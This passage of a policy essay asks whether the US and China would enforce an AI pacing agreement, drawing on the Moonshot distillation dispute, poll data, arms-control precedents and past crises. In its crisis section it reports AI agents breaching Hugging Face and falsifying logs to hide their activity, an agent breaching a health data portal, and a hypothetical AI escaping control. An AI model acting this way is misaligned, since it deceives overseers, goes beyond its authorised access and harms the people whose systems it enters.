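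Beijing replied within five days. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the accusation unfounded and promised "all necessary measures" if the United States substantially harmed Chinese interests. The ministry argued that Chinese models had come out at about the same time as the leading American ones, and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. It also said that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, which put American businesses among the loudest opponents of a penalty.

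NDTV reported that by mid-September, about eight weeks after the accusation, the administration had held back from sanctioning Chinese companies over distillation. It had also not added them to the Entity List, which would have required suppliers to get a licence to sell them American technology. The accusation had meanwhile become more specific. Anthropic said that Moonshot had routed nearly 300,000 user requests through Claude and presented the answers as its own.

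The timing helps to explain the hesitation. Xi was due at the White House the following week, and officials expected to extend the truce over rare earths and tariffs. By September, a threat of sanctions that had seemed acceptable in July put that summit at risk. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told NDTV that leaders have to weigh AI against the other issues they face, including the war in Iran and rare earths.

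Sanctions could also have badly set back negotiations on AI safety, according to analysts cited by Shafaqna. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told NDTV that if the United States wants cooperation on AI, China would like it to remove export controls and Entity List designations. A government that wants an AI agreement with China therefore has a reason to be lenient with Chinese companies. That reason would be stronger once an agreement existed, because a harsh response to a breach could end the whole agreement.

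On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese access to rented chips, and Beijing objected. Moonshot expects the rule to slow its releases, but the rule covers Chinese companies in general and doesn't punish anyone for copying a model. It shows that the administration will risk a dispute with China to protect the American lead. Under an AI agreement, the administration would have to take similar risks to enforce limits that also bound American companies.

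The Moonshot affair is an imperfect test because no agreement prohibited distillation, the harm was mainly commercial, and the two sides disputed the facts. A training run far above an agreed limit would be a clearer and much more serious offence. But the proposed penalty was much smaller than anything an AI agreement would need. The United States could have sanctioned a few companies without asking an ally to join, yet after eight weeks it had not done so. Two years into the pause in Gan's model, a delay of that length would use up about a third of the time available.

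### Public concern and its price

Many people want AI development to slow down. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of respondents said that AI was developing too fast. That July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for restraint, even though a slowdown could cost their employers money. US Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA.

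The most influential industry statement, *We Must Pace the Frontier* by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), gives two reasons for slowing down. AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out the July attack on Hugging Face. Amodei concedes that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal damage, but he worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

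His plan has three steps, and each needs more political will than the one before:

- Each company admits outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has committed to this by itself.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which in some cases would need government support for legal reasons.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

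Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He also says that coordinated pacing would give developers this time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. If so, restraint would require little sacrifice, which helps to explain its appeal. Sanctions to enforce it against a country that broke away would still be expensive.

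The poll result has the same limitation, because people can think that AI is moving too fast and still oppose slowing it if that means higher prices, lost exports or a cyberattack on a foreign data centre. To measure support for enforcement, a survey would have to name such consequences. Support would also depend on who the violator was, since many people who would gladly sanction China might object to shutting down an American company.

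Voters will sometimes support sanctions even if they raise prices at home. In March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Quinnipiac poll found that 71% of Americans would support a ban on Russian oil even if it raised petrol prices. President Biden announced the ban the next day. But the United States bought little of its oil from Russia, and by the end of the year Western governments had designed a price cap to reduce Russia's income while keeping its oil flowing to other buyers, to avoid a worldwide shortage. Public support may also be harder to win for enforcing an AI agreement, because people saw the invasion on television, whereas the evidence of an AI violation might be an unusual pattern of electricity use.

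President Trump, who would make most enforcement decisions, says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA. He adds that the technology has some bad elements and needs watching. The day after the Shenzhen summit, he said that the United States and China could work together on safeguards, but also that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, concluded that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

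A president who holds that view might be eager to punish Chinese violations, but he would be less likely to accept Chinese penalties for American violations or to stop an American company that had just made a breakthrough. China is unlikely to sign an agreement enforced only against itself, so whether the United States would accept enforcement matters as much as whether it would punish China.

### Why will may fail when it is needed

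A government that suspects a violation has to decide before it is certain. Let x be the probability that the violation is real, e the chance that enforcement would stop it, and H what stopping it is worth. Let K be the cost of enforcement, including retaliation, and W the extra cost of punishing an innocent country. A government that weighs only these things should act when

x × e × H > K + (1 − x) × W.

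Take invented values of 100 for H, 20 for K and 60 for W. If enforcement has an 80% chance of working, the government should act once it is 57% sure. If a capability jump reduces that chance to 30%, it needs to be 89% sure. If the stronger country can also retaliate harder, raising K to 30, the government has to be completely certain. If K rises any further, it should not act at all.

Evidence about AI is rarely that good. In the example based on Ho and colleagues' simulations, more than three-quarters of alarms from public benchmarks would be false, so an alarm alone would justify less than 25% confidence. Better intelligence would help, but a government that relied on secret sources would have trouble persuading its allies and voters. The accused country would publish its own explanation within days, as China did over Moonshot.

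Enforcement would also cost a few companies and regions a lot of business, while everyone would benefit a little from a safer world. Iklé expected democracies to hesitate over the burden of enforcement, and organised interests make them more hesitant. American farmers, for example, would notice a cancelled soybean contract much sooner than a training run that went unpunished. Trump planned to ask Xi in Shenzhen to buy more from those farmers. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that a farm deal could help Trump politically after the Republicans' midterm losses, particularly in agricultural states.

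Allies may also hold back because they could get the benefit of sanctions without paying for them. Suppose a successful embargo is worth 10 to the Netherlands, and joining would cost it 4. If the embargo would succeed anyway, the Netherlands gains 10 by staying out and only 6 by joining. If the embargo would fail unless the Dutch withheld their chipmaking machines, the Netherlands gains nothing by staying out and 6 by joining. Allies are therefore less likely to free-ride on an embargo of chipmaking equipment, where each supplier is hard to replace, than on general trade sanctions. But the violator could offer an indispensable supplier a better deal.

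Nobody can compel these governments to take part. Chatham House, a British research institute, judges that the UN generally cannot override states' political will on technology, and that seeking consensus there tends to produce the weakest terms everyone will accept.

Fear of a stronger rival can make governments either more cautious about enforcement or more willing to resist. The Moonshot case suggests that Washington became more careful as Chinese leverage grew. That leverage came from minerals rather than superior AI, and a country with a decisive advantage in cyberattacks would be more frightening. But threatened states also band together, as most of Europe did after Russia invaded Ukraine. They are probably more likely to resist while they still think they can succeed, which again favours acting on early warning signs.

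### How long a deal might last

The Plan A team has tried to estimate how long political commitment to an agreement would last, and puts the chance that the deal breaks down or degrades significantly within ten years at about 50%. Friedman gives the figure as roughly 48%. If the risk were the same every year, it would be 6% to 7% a year, and the deal would have about a 28% chance of failing within its first five years.

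The estimate is a judgement, and its closest precedents are arms control agreements. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander cites START and New START, which together lasted a few decades, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. A rough check against six well-known agreements gives somewhat more reason for hope.

| Agreement | Took effect | First open breakdown | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
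| ABM Treaty, on missile defences | 1972 | The United States found the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983 | 11 |
| INF Treaty, on intermediate-range missiles | 1988 | The United States accused Russia of a violation in 2014 | 26 |
| START | 1994 | None before it expired in 2009 | – |
| Agreed Framework with North Korea | 1994 | Collapsed in 2002 over a suspected enrichment programme | 8 |
| New START | 2011 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023 | 12 |
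| Iran nuclear deal | 2016 | The United States left in 2018 | 2 |

Only two of the six agreements broke down openly within ten years. The sample is small and hand-picked, but both were political deals that no American president submitted to the Senate as a treaty, and an AI agreement between two presidents would probably take the same form. The comparison isn't exact, because both deals concerned countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. AI changes much faster than missiles do, so one party is more likely to decide the limits are out of date. An estimate of 50% seems reasonable, though it may be optimistic for a deal that depends on two leaders. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

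Governments can also abandon their commitments without cheating. Messmer (2026), in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, writes that over the past twenty years the United States and Russia have both ignored, suspended, left or violated a wide range of arms control treaties. Some strategists had come to see the ABM and INF treaties as too constraining. According to the Arms Control Association, when New START was about to expire, Vladimir Putin proposed that both countries keep to its central limits for just one more year, and Donald Trump declined.

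Alexander concludes that an agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two, before it collapses. This is sensible if the purpose is to finish a defined programme of safety research, but less helpful if the research takes longer than expected, because the parties would face the most pressure to continue just as the agreement became most fragile.

Governments may also never adopt an agreement. According to Friedman, Plan A's individual authors give it between a 3% and a 15% chance of happening. 80,000 Hours reports a range of 5% to 20% for Plan A or something like it. Combined with a 50% chance of surviving ten years, these estimates imply a roughly 2% to 10% chance that governments will adopt such a deal and keep it intact for a decade.

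Friedman thinks the plan is wrong about why governments disagree. The plan assumes that China's leaders will change their minds once they understand how much is at stake. Friedman argues that they could fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to a stronger shared system that exposed their research. Monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but it can't give the state a reason to keep accepting the rule as its power and leadership change.

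### What a crisis could change

The more hopeful view is that a serious incident would quickly change these calculations. Alexander, citing the economist Milton Friedman, says that real political change happens only in a crisis and favours whoever already has a plausible plan. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council makes a grimmer version of this argument about military AI, telling VOA that he expects fatal mistakes to recur until a catastrophic one forces everyone to reconsider.

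Chatham House (2026) examined earlier crises for lessons about AI. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments strengthened international bank regulation through the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules. The 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks led them to strengthen national cyber authorities and helped clarify what conduct in cyberspace was unacceptable. The response to COVID-19 was disjointed. Chatham House concludes that crisis-driven governance works best when it can build on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring.

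The Hugging Face attack was a small test of governments' willingness to accept burdensome measures. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents penetrated the company's platform during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Within about two months, Amodei had called for pacing, and the United States and China had agreed to create the incident channel but not to limit anything. This suggests that governments first choose the measures that burden them least, though a worse incident would probably lead them to do more.

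Whether a crisis made governments more willing to enforce an agreement would depend heavily on the kind of crisis. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and caused thousands of deaths, both governments could see the technology as a common threat. If one country used AI to attack the other, the victim might become far more willing to impose sanctions but far less willing to sign an agreement. If the crisis was a sudden breakthrough by a rival, many officials would conclude that their country should race harder. Even a crisis unrelated to AI could weaken enforcement. The attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, led the United States to waive its nuclear sanctions on Pakistan.

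Fear also fades faster than governments build institutions. Governments agreed the final part of Basel III in 2017, nine years after the 2008 financial crash, and planned to apply it from January 2022. In 2020 they delayed the start by a year because of COVID-19, and the United States, Britain and the European Union all missed the new date. Their banks had complained about the cost, and by then few voters were thinking about 2008. The reforms still left banks stronger than before the crisis, but the momentum did not last long enough to complete them on time.

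An AI agreement might need years of sustained effort before it could enforce much. Alexander writes that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare. Friedman says Plan A then goes from immature prototypes to accounting for nearly all of the world's AI computing power in about three years, although by its own assessment core parts of the work have not started or are not on track. Americans would vote in at least one national election during that time. Friedman also warns that state capacity is not a "general reservoir that governments unlock when sufficiently frightened". A frightened president would still need money from Congress, rulings from the courts and cooperation from the companies that own the data centres.

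A crisis is more useful to governments that have prepared for it. They could develop monitoring equipment, require companies to report incidents and draft sanctions laws before anything goes wrong, at a small fraction of the cost of an embargo. If a disaster then created the will to act, they could act on it in the first few weeks. Friedman would start with narrow obligations and reversible concessions, supported by domestic laws that can survive a change of leadership. Under such laws, a president who wanted to ignore a violation would have to ask Congress to stop sanctions, instead of just failing to impose them.
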